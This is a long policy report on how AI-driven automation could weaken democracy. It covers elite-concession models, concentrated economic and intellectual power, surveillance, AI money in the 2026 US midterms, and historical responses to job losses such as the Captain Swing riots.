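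The example is too simple in at least two ways. Repression can fail, and automation would make the elite richer. Suppose the elite has an income of 60 and repression has a one-in-ten chance of ending in a revolution that takes everything. The elite can still expect 49.5 on average from repression, far more than the 20 it would keep under democracy.

But if the elite's income grows to 600 and voters still want only 40, democracy leaves the elite 560, while repression leaves it 535.5 on average, so conceding becomes the better choice. If voters instead want the same two-thirds of the elite's income as before, democracy leaves the elite only 200, and it represses again. The elite's choice therefore depends largely on whether voters would settle for a decent living or insist on a fixed share of the elite's growing income.

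### The argument that democracy is a passing phase

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, uses this kind of theory to make a long-run forecast. He argues that democracy has been very rare, that industrialization gave elites less to lose by accepting it, and that full automation would undo the conditions that made this true. He concludes that a major decline in democracy over the coming centuries is more likely than not, though he doesn't claim much confidence in the theory.

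#### Democracy has been rare

States have existed for about five thousand years, and until roughly two hundred years ago nearly all of them were dictatorships. The best-known exceptions, a few small states in ancient Greece, were close to democratic for only a couple of centuries. Two hundred years is a short time for a social trend. Witch-hunting, for example, took off in Europe in the early sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth.

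This is a fair warning against taking democracy for granted, but the argument depends largely on the choice of comparison. Christianity, Islam and the state have all lasted far longer than two centuries without a general reversal. In addition, almost all the dictatorships in the record ruled farming societies. If industry changed politics, their long history is a poor guide to what industrial countries will do.

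#### Industry made democracy cheaper to accept

Landowners had reason to fear poor voters, since a government can divide an estate among farmers fairly easily and the owner can't take the land abroad. Factory owners had less to fear, because a car factory, for example, is hard to split up without wrecking it, and its owner can build the next one in another country. They also benefited from some of what voters wanted, such as schools, because they needed workers who could read. Meanwhile, refusing reform became riskier because workers lived close together in cities, a stoppage in one industry could halt several others, and armies needed huge numbers of men.

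*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arise and finds that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars. Governments were asking people to risk their lives and pay higher taxes, and the vote was a credible form of compensation.

In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ansell and Samuels argue that democracy tends to emerge when rising groups who are shut out of politics demand influence because they have more to lose. They dispute the idea that elites mainly feared the poor. The rising groups fear the ruler, and autocracy is a greater threat to property than democracy, according to a summary of the book. On this account, growing income inequality can promote democracy, as newly prosperous people try to protect what they have.

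This explains the Act of 1832 better than Acemoglu and Robinson's model does, since the new voters were middle-class people with property, but it explains votes for workers less well. Acemoglu and Robinson found little sign that Britain's middle classes wanted workers to vote, apart from a few radical members of parliament. One leading opponent of reform warned that it would let the poor tax the rich.

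The rival account is only partly reassuring when applied to automation. The owners of AI companies might well want independent courts and a strong legislature to stop a president from seizing their data centres, which would give them a reason to defend liberty. But they would have much less reason to defend everybody's right to vote, because a legislature elected only by property owners would protect them just as well.

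Some evidence also counts against the idea that elites accepted democracy out of fear. Von Knebel reports that armed populations are at most weakly correlated with democracy across countries. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but overthrowing Muammar Gaddafi still required help from NATO air power. The review concludes that fear of removal was probably not the main cause of modern democracy and that the need for soldiers may have mattered more.

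But private gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat Acemoglu and Robinson have in mind. In Germany in 1918, the danger came from mutinous army units and a collapsing economy. Sweden also counts against a purely military explanation. It stayed out of the First World War, yet its conservatives accepted full democracy in 1918 after mass protests at home and revolutions in Russia and Germany.

Unrest and the need for soldiers most likely both mattered, and wars often produced them together. The dispute is less important for the future of democracy than it looks, because advanced machines could replace soldiers as well as workers who might strike.

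#### Full automation would undo these conditions

People without jobs cannot strike, and a government with autonomous weapons has less need to persuade anyone to enlist. Garfinkel adds that elites would have more to lose from elections. Many voters would live on public payments and might demand far more redistribution. It would be obvious that the rich had not earned their wealth by working, and spending on schools and health would no longer bring the rich better workers.

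Similar worries go back at least to *When the Robots Rise* (The National Interest, 2016), which asked whether the owners of machines would keep honouring other people's claims once they no longer needed those people to staff companies or fight wars. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) develops the point into a scenario. Owners, skilled people and ordinary workers have always depended on one another, but if AI and humanoid robots ended that dependence, elites would have a reason to dismantle reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, meaning that it may be unlikely but would be catastrophic.

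Democracy could end without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve people partly because people steer them openly, above all by voting, and partly because states cannot function without people to pay taxes, fill offices and serve in the army. Even a totalitarian government needs human agents in its security services, and they can refuse orders.

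Kulveit and colleagues expect this dependence to shrink gradually. Ministries hand work to AI to save money, and armies do so to keep up with rivals that already have. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly rely on AI systems for advice and for drafting and carrying out laws. Once the state needs little from its citizens and can stop protests before they grow, the government can take away their rights more easily. The rich and powerful are also at risk, since politicians too may lose control of decisions.

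This account is difficult to test because no state has ever run without people. The nearest comparison is with resource states, which live on income from oil or similar resources and need their citizens' taxes less. The account also assumes that as states depend less on their citizens, voters will not use the power they still have to protect democracy. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those who hold back from automating lose out to rivals. That is convincing for armies and many companies, but much less so for courts or election offices, where a country could insist on human staff without falling far behind.

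The premise also assumes full automation. Under partial automation, some workers could still strike, and a small group, such as the technicians who keep power grids and data centres running, might gain leverage. But they would have little obligation to use it for anyone else, and a government could buy off a few thousand people far more cheaply than several million.

Automation's military effects are also uncertain. Von Knebel thinks drones will reduce the need for military personnel but will not replace all of them soon. Autonomous weapons could also spread to groups outside the state. Governments would then fear their people again, which could help preserve democracy but would be dangerous.

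Writers disagree about whether AI would make wealth easier to tax. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects AI assets to be highly mobile because digital know-how can move almost anywhere. Owners who can leave have less to fear from voters. Von Knebel's review raises the opposite possibility, that computing power and data will resemble oil, which owners cannot take abroad, so rulers fight to control it.

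Each is right about part of the industry. A company can copy software to another country. It cannot move a finished data centre, but it can build the next one elsewhere. In Boix's more hopeful case, elites would tolerate democracy because voters could not tax them much, but people without wages would need the revenue from those taxes more than anything else.

### Creating a democracy and keeping one

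Most of this history concerns why elites allowed democracy to begin, but rich countries today already have it. The question for them is whether anyone powerful would gain from ending it. Acemoglu and Robinson's first model can't be used to study this, because it assumes that an elite which has extended the vote can't take it back. They justify this assumption by arguing that once people can vote and have formed parties, it is relatively hard to exclude them.

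Their second model drops the assumption and lets the elite mount a coup. A coup disrupts the economy, so the elite weighs that loss against the taxes it would escape. Now the poor have a commitment problem. They would promise low taxes to prevent a coup, but once the danger had passed, the majority would vote to raise them. The elite knows this and may stage a coup even though a believable promise would have left everyone better off.

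Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) conclude that very unequal societies are less likely to stay democratic and may move in and out of democracy. In more equal societies, the rich pay less redistributive tax, so they gain less from a coup. Argentina is their clearest example of instability. It introduced universal male suffrage in 1912, lost democracy to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and restored it in 1946, 1973 and 1983.

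In this model, coups happen in recessions, when there is less income to disrupt, so democracy should be relatively safe during an automation boom. But this protection depends on turmoil damaging production, and much of that damage comes from strikes against the coup. Factories and data centres that need few workers might keep operating during a strike.

The model also gives a reason to redistribute assets and not just income. Land reform or better schooling permanently reduces inequality, so voters have less reason to demand high taxes later, and the rich have less reason to overthrow democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson think such reforms helped Costa Rica keep its democracy after 1948. Constitutional limits on taxes could also reassure the rich, if they expect the limits to last.

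The dangerous time is between announcing a reform and carrying it out. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973, in which elites acted partly to stop land reform. Universal basic capital could provoke the same reaction if a government proposed it only after owners had become very powerful. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI tokens, argues that governments should pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

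Democracies may also have lasted because they performed well. Von Knebel reviews evidence that democracies have a good record in war, and an estimate that income per person rises by about 20% after a country democratises. Von Knebel also reviews the argument that open societies handle information better than central planners, as the Soviet Union's failures suggest. AI might weaken that advantage by helping autocrats process huge amounts of information centrally. It is unclear how much this matters, since findings conflict even on whether democracies are more innovative.

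These models largely leave out habit. Their elites care only about income, whereas real judges, officers and business owners in old democracies grew up with elections, and many would think it wrong to abolish them. Garfinkel accepts that the theory ignores important cultural factors. Habit probably matters more for keeping democracy than it did for creating it, because hardly anyone in power in 1832 had lived in a democracy.

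But habits protect democracy through people in a position to act on them, such as an officer who refuses to fire on a crowd or an official who refuses to falsify a count. If machines took over those posts, people with the same values would have fewer ways to stop a determined government. Kulveit and colleagues' concern about staffing seems strongest here, and a country could reduce the problem by keeping people in such posts.

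### Rich democracies and recent backsliding

The record of rich democracies is the best evidence against a sudden collapse. Boix counts 69 changes from democracy to dictatorship between 1800 and 2007, such as Germany's in 1933. Half happened in countries with an income per person below $2,500, and a third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000. About a dozen happened between $5,000 and $10,000, and none above $10,000. These figures are in 1996 dollars, so $10,000 would be roughly $20,000 today.

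Boix argues that an extra dollar matters less to people who already have plenty, so high earners become more willing to accept taxes and losing elections as countries grow richer. Extreme poverty, once a major source of riots and coups, has also mostly disappeared from rich countries. Boix cites research he co-authored, which found that a high level of development cancels the harm inequality does to democratic stability. He is much less hopeful about poorer countries, which could lose factories to automated plants in rich ones.

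The figures don't show what would happen after full automation, because every rich democracy in them depended on its people's work and taxed their wages. Wealth and the need for workers came together, so we can't tell from the record which of them protected democracy. The oil monarchies are rich without needing much of their citizens' labour, but they don't help separate the two because they were never democracies and so aren't in a count of democratic breakdowns. Boix considers a similar problem, that high income may just be a proxy for the relatively low inequality of the twentieth century, though he thinks the evidence is against this explanation.

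The count also stops in 2007, and the years since have been worse. Data that von Knebel cites show 42 countries becoming more autocratic in 2023. Another study in the review counts 36 democratic breakdowns in a period of weakening resilience that began in the early 1990s. Neither number disproves Boix's finding. A country can become more autocratic while remaining a democracy, or without ever having been one, and the 36 breakdowns partly overlap with Boix's period. Wealth makes a decline less likely to start but, more worryingly, gives no protection once it has started. Only about a fifth of the democracies that began to decline avoided a breakdown.

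Hungary is the hardest case for the $10,000 threshold. It is a European Union member with per capita income well above that level, yet under Viktor Orbán the governing party rewrote the constitution and the electoral rules and brought much of the press under friendly ownership. Some researchers stopped counting Hungary as a democracy, while others disagreed because opposition parties still contested elections. Whether Hungary breaks Boix's pattern therefore depends on how democracy is defined.

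Hungary's decline also looked very different from the coups in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which elites who fear high taxes use the army to end democracy. Hungarian voters elected the government that weakened their institutions, and then re-elected it several times.

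## Economic and intellectual power in few hands

In November 2018 the owners of more than 400 Hungarian newspapers, websites and broadcasters gave them to a single foundation run by allies of Orbán's government. The government gained a large advantage over the opposition press without banning it. Wealth can buy influence in this way, but the owners of advanced AI might hold intellectual power as well as economic power.

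Economic power is control of income and of an input that others need. Intellectual power is control of the systems that advise, persuade and monitor people, and that make discoveries. Editors, research laboratories and secret police have long had some of this power, but a few AI companies could end up doing the work of all of them.

A company can have economic power without intellectual power, or the reverse. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, can choose its customers but has no say in what chatbots tell voters. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, lets anyone download its models for free, so it earns nothing from many of the people who use them. But it trained the models to avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and every copy avoids them unless somebody retrains it. Even if a government taxed away all of an AI company's profits, the company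 would still control what its models tell people.

### Routes to political power

The most familiar route to political influence is money. Carvalho expects AI owners to spend some of their new wealth on lobbying, donations, patronage and the media. Boix adds that owners could push for laws that keep out competitors, which would protect the income that pays for the lobbying.

Governments may also come to depend on a few companies. In Carvalho's account, the government loses income tax revenue and so has to strike a deal with the AI industry over taxes on companies and capital. In return, the industry gains a say in what the government funds. A higher tax on AI companies could therefore increase their influence if the state had few other sources of money.

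Once most businesses need AI to compete, a leading supplier could also punish a critic by cutting off access. Or it could keep taking the critic's money and supply a worse or subtly misdirected model, which Carvalho thinks the victim would find hard to detect and harder to prove. The same threat exists between countries. If American companies supplied much of Europe's cognitive labour, they could withdraw it, with an effect like that of a general strike.

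The people with this power may mean well, but Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues that "good intentions are not a governance system." In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) writes that a company that controls access to the best technology can start to see itself as the technology's governor.

An assistant that advises a hundred million people can favour one side without threats or lies, just by choosing which facts to mention first. There is some reason to doubt that this persuasion would work, because political campaigns have generally found it hard to change votes. But people are suspicious of campaign adverts, and they may be less wary of an assistant that recently did their tax return.

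### A merger of industry and state

Carvalho combines these routes into a worst-case scenario. It requires a "moat", meaning that the best AI stays expensive to build and rivals can't cheaply catch up. In this scenario, competition with China and the desire for growth lead the US government to exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy, copyright and data protection. The government also funds them, picks a few winners and guards their models against theft. Eventually the companies and the security agencies are no longer clearly separate, and Carvalho calls the merged body the "AI complex".

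The complex then absorbs the businesses around it. Government backing lets it borrow cheaply to buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and companies that sell AI applications. It can also take profits from customers it doesn't own by raising prices once they depend on it, which economists call hold-up. Suppose an insurer spends $10 million a year on claims staff, and an AI supplier offers to do the work for $4 million. The insurer accepts and dismisses the staff. The supplier can then raise its price to just under $10 million and take nearly all of the saving. It might even be able to charge more than $10 million for a while, because hiring and training new staff would also cost the insurer money.

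A second supplier with an equally good model would stop this. The scenario therefore depends on the leading companies acting together, or on the government keeping their number small. Carvalho thinks that both are plausible and that the change could happen gradually, without much political opposition.

Some evidence fits the early steps. The US Defense Department doubled its funding for AI research between 2020 and 2024, and the backers of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture, announced it at the White House in January 2025. But this shows only that the government works closely with the industry, as it long has with aerospace. Carvalho also seems to have underestimated local opposition. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in the November 2026 elections. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026)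 reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors the next morning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data-centre capacity.

### Surveillance and the cost of repression

Intellectual power is most dangerous in the hands of a government that wants to stay in office by force. Boix explains that dictators usually lack the information to tell sincere supporters from pretenders, who may desert them all at once.

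Better information lets a government repress its opponents with less backlash, because the police can target them. In a hypothetical city, 1,000 people are organising a revolt. If the police know only the organisers' districts, they might arrest 50,000 people and still miss half of the organisers. If they can read everyone's messages, they arrest just the 1,000. If each arrest turns ten friends and relatives against the government, it makes up to 500,000 enemies through the mass arrests, compared with 10,000 through the targeted ones. Boix adds that targeted repression is also less likely to bring foreign sanctions.

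Surveillance used to require many people. East Germany's secret police had roughly 90,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informants to watch a population of 16 million, and the regime still fell in 1989. AI can do much of the listening and reading. By 2017 China had 176 million surveillance cameras, many of which could turn the features of passers-by into data, and it was testing software to identify particular voices in phone calls.

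The best evidence that this works is research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, which Carvalho describes. Local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and this reduces unrest. The purchases also encourage Chinese companies to develop better systems, which China exports to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

Digital technology can also help the opposition. People join a protest when they expect others to join, and phones make it easier to find out whether others will. In 2010 the political scientist Larry Diamond called the internet a "liberation technology" for this reason. But Boix reports that later research found little evidence that digital tools had helped opposition movements democratise authoritarian states.

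Boix concludes that AI mostly helps whoever already holds power, so its effects depend on where a country starts. Countries with working constitutions and strong civil societies can pass laws against abuse, while autocracies become more secure. This is fairly reassuring for Norway, but much less so for a country like Orbán's Hungary, where the party that would use AI surveillance could also write the laws on it. And if elites share power only when using force would be worse for them, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's models, cheap surveillance gives them less reason to share it.

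### The loop between inequality and weak democracy

Economic power can also reinforce itself. Bell and Korinek describe a loop in which inequality weakens democracy and a weakened democracy does less to reduce inequality. They think a sudden shock, such as mass displacement of workers by AI, could speed up this loop and leave a society stuck with much larger income gaps and less say for ordinary citizens.

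Whether the loop runs out of control depends on its strength. Suppose automation raises the income share of the richest tenth by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that each point gained lets the rich block enough redistribution to gain another k points in the next round. The total increase is

10 + 10k + 10k² + … = 10 / (1 − k), if k is between 0 and 1

If k is 0.2, the total is 12.5 points, so the loop adds little. The total rises to 20 points if k is 0.5 and to 50 if k is 0.8. If k is 1 or more, the process stops only when the rich have nearly everything. If voters respond to inequality by electing governments that redistribute more, k is negative and the loop shrinks the original shock.

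Much of the disagreement about AI and democracy comes from different views about the value of k. Nobody has a good estimate of it, but research on money and policy in the United States gives some idea.

### Does money decide policy?

Until the early 1990s, the richest 0.01% of US households gave 10–15% of all contributions to federal campaigns, according to Boix. In 2012 they gave 40%. Trade unions had once given about as much as these households, but by 2012 they gave a quarter as much. Union membership had also fallen, from a third of American workers after the Second World War to around 10%.

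These figures show that politicians rely more on rich donors than they used to, but not that the donors get the laws they want. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested that in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether Americans favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among middle-income people and among affluent people, at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded the positions of powerful interest groups and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

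Support from middle-income people, taken alone, predicted adoption fairly well. But Gilens and Page then put all three groups into one statistical model to estimate the effect of each while holding the others constant. Going from the lowest to the highest level of support among the affluent raised the predicted chance of adoption by 76 percentage points, compared with 56 points for interest groups and 3 for middle-income people. The 3-point effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

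The evidence is weaker than newspapers suggested when they reported this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy. Middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence with a statistical model. Omar Bashir showed in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) that this method can badly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. The model also explains only about 7% of the variation in which proposals succeed.

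*When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reports that majorities of the affluent and middle-income groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. This small advantage suggests that k is positive but well below 1.

Automation could make the old results a poor guide, however. Gilens and Page pointed out that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want because affluent people happen to want them too. Most people in both groups live on wages, which may be one reason they agree so often. If affluent people came to live on dividends and ordinary citizens on public payments, they would probably disagree far more. A household at the 90th percentile also earned only roughly $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Its members are more likely to be doctors or managers than owners of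 AI companies, so the study provides little evidence about how much influence a billionaire has over policy.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first large test of AI money in politics. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, funded by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal rules to replace state laws. Its main opponent, Public First, supported candidates who favoured stricter rules. By September an arm of Public First had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

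Leading the Future's record is weaker than its win rate suggests. At least 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. It spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. It also spent over $2 million to help elect Byron Donalds governor of Florida, who then supported the kind of state regulation the group's donors oppose.

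Its biggest success came in a New York primary, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the author of the state's AI law. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million to support him. But NDTV Profit reports that his defeat mobilised advocates of regulation. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million.

The industry's main difficulty was that voters disliked AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that one of Leading the Future's first adverts praised "American technology investment" without mentioning AI directly. Much larger spending also failed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million to support Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all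 the statewide races.

These results are evidence against the idea that owners can simply buy elections, at least on a subject voters care about. They are weaker evidence that AI money has no power, because the winning side had AI money too. Gage counted $27.9 million in spending reported to regulators for the pro-industry committees and $44.4 million for those that wanted stricter rules. Voters may have got what they wanted partly because one AI company helped pay for it.

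The industry can also stop a law without winning elections, because a bill has to pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, but the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections.

These sums were tiny compared with what the industry could afford. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that OpenAI alone was expected to earn $13 billion in 2025. Gage's total of $72.3 million for both sides is about half of one percent of that.

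### The leaked Anthropic bill

Companies can have more influence over the text of a law, which few voters read. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been sharing with a few congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only to prevent an imminent and foreseeable disaster that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control. Even then, officials would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

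Anthropic's draft AI safety bill angered many safety advocates. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and arguably made it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised clearer wording on the powers that states would keep (statement reproduced in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

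Charlie Bullock thought the draft fairly reasonable but weaker than it should have been. In a comment quoted in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, Bullock points out that a president with strong emergency powers could use them against an AI company he disliked. Anyone worried about concentrated power therefore faces a tradeoff. If officials can't act without a judge, companies are harder to control, but it is also harder for a government to take over the industry in the way Carvalho fears.

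Cimino explained that policymakers had wanted to see what Anthropic's ideas would look like as a bill. This ordinary request shows how experts gain influence when legislators who don't understand a technology ask the people who build it to help write the rules. In this case, a leak, a free press and rival experts exposed the draft before it became law, but we don't know how many other drafts never leak.

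### Is AI a natural monopoly?

AI companies would have far less power if rivals could easily catch up with them. But better models attract more users, whose data can make the models better still. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve a market more cheaply than two. This usually happens when starting up is expensive and each extra customer costs little. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) raises a similar concern and calls for action against monopoly at several levels of the industry.

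Goldstein and Salib disagree, arguing that training costs are small compared with the size of the market. On their rough figures, a leading model might cost $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and bring in more than $10 billion. One company could serve everyone for $6 billion. Two companies sharing the same users would spend $7 billion between them, because each has to train a model. This is still a natural monopoly by the strict definition, but the second company adds only a sixth to the total cost, and the revenue would cover both.

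Matching an existing AI model also costs much less than being the first to build one that good. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek trained a better one for just over $5 million, excluding the cost of the research needed to work out how to do it. Goldstein and Salib add that user data now matters less, because companies improve their models mainly by training them to solve problems whose answers can be checked.

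Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, regularly match what the best models could do about six months earlier, according to Goldstein and Salib. Carvalho accepts that cheap AI would remove much of the danger. The insurer in the hold-up example could switch to a free model, and a country cut off by American suppliers could run its own.

This protection lasts only as long as somebody keeps publishing good models. Alderson warns in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that companies may stop, which would leave a handful of firms free to raise prices. Carvalho adds that governments could restrict powerful models for security reasons, which would also shield those firms from competition. A six-month delay makes little difference to a company that wants its accounts done, but it could be decisive in a cyberattack.

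Competition also reduces profits more reliably than it reduces influence. Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only 1% as profit, because competition keeps prices low. Wealth inequality falls in this scenario, but they still call the companies immensely powerful. In this report's terms, the companies would have enormous intellectual power despite profits that are modest for their size.

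### Who owns the compute

Goldstein and Salib's argument is about models, but cheap models don't make chips and data centres cheap. They agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing are more concentrated than the market for models, and that a company there could capture the gains. They don't predict whether this concentration will last, since AMD, Intel and Google are trying to take business from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* likewise treats computing power as a point where a few companies could hold back everyone else, even if AI applications spread widely.

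Cheap AI models could even make the owners of compute richer. In the economic model by Growiec and colleagues, AI software eventually earns almost nothing because it is so plentiful, and the income goes to the owners of the scarce hardware that runs it. An open-weight model adds to the supply of software and increases demand for chips.

Compute also determines how much intellectual power a free model gives its users. If a newspaper with 100 chips and a security agency with a million download the same model, the agency can run 10,000 times as many copies. The agency can then read every message in the country, while the newspaper can do smaller jobs such as checking the government's budget figures.

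In a competitive rental market, the newspaper could afford to rent more chips. But the rent would go to the chips' owners, who could refuse to serve a newspaper that had annoyed the government. Boix describes a more hopeful possibility, in which AI makes machines so cheap that almost anyone can set up an automated workshop. That would raise many people's incomes, but it would not necessarily change their share of the compute. If the price of chips halves, households and companies can all buy twice as many for the same money, which leaves their shares unchanged.

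## How voters and governments respond to job losses

The owners of AI may gain a great deal of influence, but they will remain a tiny fraction of the electorate. A government that lets automation impoverish millions of voters should expect to lose office, so it has a strong reason to repair the harm. Boix thinks democracy would probably survive in rich countries, mainly because of this process of electoral correction and because of their wealth.

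Suppose a new technology puts people out of work, and some of them begin to doubt that elections are worth respecting. Politicians who fear losing the next election adopt new policies, such as paying for retraining or restricting the technology. If the policies work, hardship eases and the doubters go back to accepting election results, even when their side loses.

According to Boix, this requires politicians who are accountable to the public and not captured by particular people or industries. The shock must also not be too large or abrupt, presumably because policies take time to pass and to work, and people have to keep trusting elections while they wait.

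The harm also has to reach voters who can change an election result. Suppose 6% of voters lose their jobs to automation, and a third of them switch from the government to the opposition. If they are spread evenly across the country, the government's lead shrinks by four percentage points, enough to decide many elections. If they all live in districts that one party wins by 30 points, few or no seats change hands, and the government can ignore them at little electoral risk.

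Boix expects the effects of job losses to be harder to correct with AI than they were in the twentieth century, because companies that employ few people may resist paying for schools and health care. Voters with no prospect of a well-paid AI job may also lose interest in training and demand money instead.

### Industrial Britain

Britain's Industrial Revolution shows how slow the response can be when the people who lose their work can't vote. Output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 but real wages by only 14%, according to estimates cited in *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018). Working hours increased by about a fifth over roughly the same period, so hourly pay probably fell by around 5%. The share of income going to profits doubled.

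Historians still dispute these wage figures. In a more optimistic series, real wages rise above their mid-eighteenth-century level in the 1820s, still two generations later. The averages also obscure differences between trades. Power looms cut hand-loom weavers' earnings to bare subsistence. In Northamptonshire, where the local cloth industry could not compete with the factories, former weavers flooded the market for farm work for decades.

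British workers sent parliament many petitions against machines, and some attacked the machines. Sawyers burned down a steam-powered sawmill in London in 1768, and crowds rioted against machinery in Lancashire in 1779. When the Luddites broke machines in 1811–13, the government sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in Spain and Portugal in 1808. Ministers thought Britain's position in trade depended on the new machinery, and ministers had little to fear from labourers at the polls.

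#### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

The best evidence that machines caused unrest comes from the Captain Swing riots, in which farm labourers burned property and smashed threshing machines across much of England. Threshing separates grain from its husks, and the work had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) located these machines through newspaper advertisements and farming surveys, then compared their locations with records of more than 3,000 incidents across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a threshing machine and 13.6% of those without one.

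That gap doesn't prove that machines caused the riots. For example, farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers were already angry, which would make the effect look too small. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the machines' effect. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to their workers' mood, and also had fewer riots in 1830. Before threshing machines spread, soil had made no difference to unrest.

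By this method, each extra threshing machine led to about 6.5 more riots. The evidence that machines increased rioting is convincing, but the estimate looks too large, since the average parish had only 0.3 incidents. The machine data come from newspaper advertisements, which missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes appear in the advertisements. Each machine in the data therefore represents several, which inflates the estimated effect per machine.

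The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes close to manufacturing towns, where a labourer could look for other work. Caprettini and Voth treat this finding as suggestive because it rests on a simpler comparison. If it is right, the danger from AI depends heavily on whether displaced people can find other work. Office workers will have fewer alternatives if software is replacing clerks, analysts and programmers at the same time.

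#### From riots to national insurance

The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Parliament's main response to rural poverty was the new Poor Law of 1834, which made it harder for people able to work to get help outside a workhouse. Labourers could not yet vote, so politicians could pass the law without fear of losing their support at the next election.

Britain introduced compulsory unemployment insurance with the National Insurance Act of 1911, a century after the first Luddite attacks and 81 years after the Captain Swing riots, in which farm labourers smashed threshing machines. The scheme covered about 2.25 million workers in trades such as building, shipbuilding and engineering, and paid seven shillings a week for up to 15 weeks a year. By then most working men could vote, and the Liberal government was competing with the new Labour Party for their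 support. Farm labourers did not get unemployment insurance until 1936.

The hundred-year gap overstates how slowly elections produced a response. Most of it passed before workers had the vote, and faster wage growth from around the middle of the century made the problem less urgent. But even after many urban workers gained the vote in 1867, 44 years passed before some of them had unemployment insurance.

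### Robots and recent elections

Workers today can vote against a government instead of destroying property. Frey and colleagues examined whether robots affected the 2016 US presidential election. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots those industries had added since 2011. They compared this exposure with the change in the Republican vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

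A county with high exposure (at the 75th percentile) swung 1.3 percentage points further towards Donald Trump than one with low exposure (at the 25th). The gap falls to about 0.4 points after adjusting for competition from Chinese imports and other differences, such as education, and comparing counties only within the same state. It is about 0.9 points when Frey and colleagues predict exposure from each area's industries in 1980, which is meant to exclude the effects of more recent local shocks.

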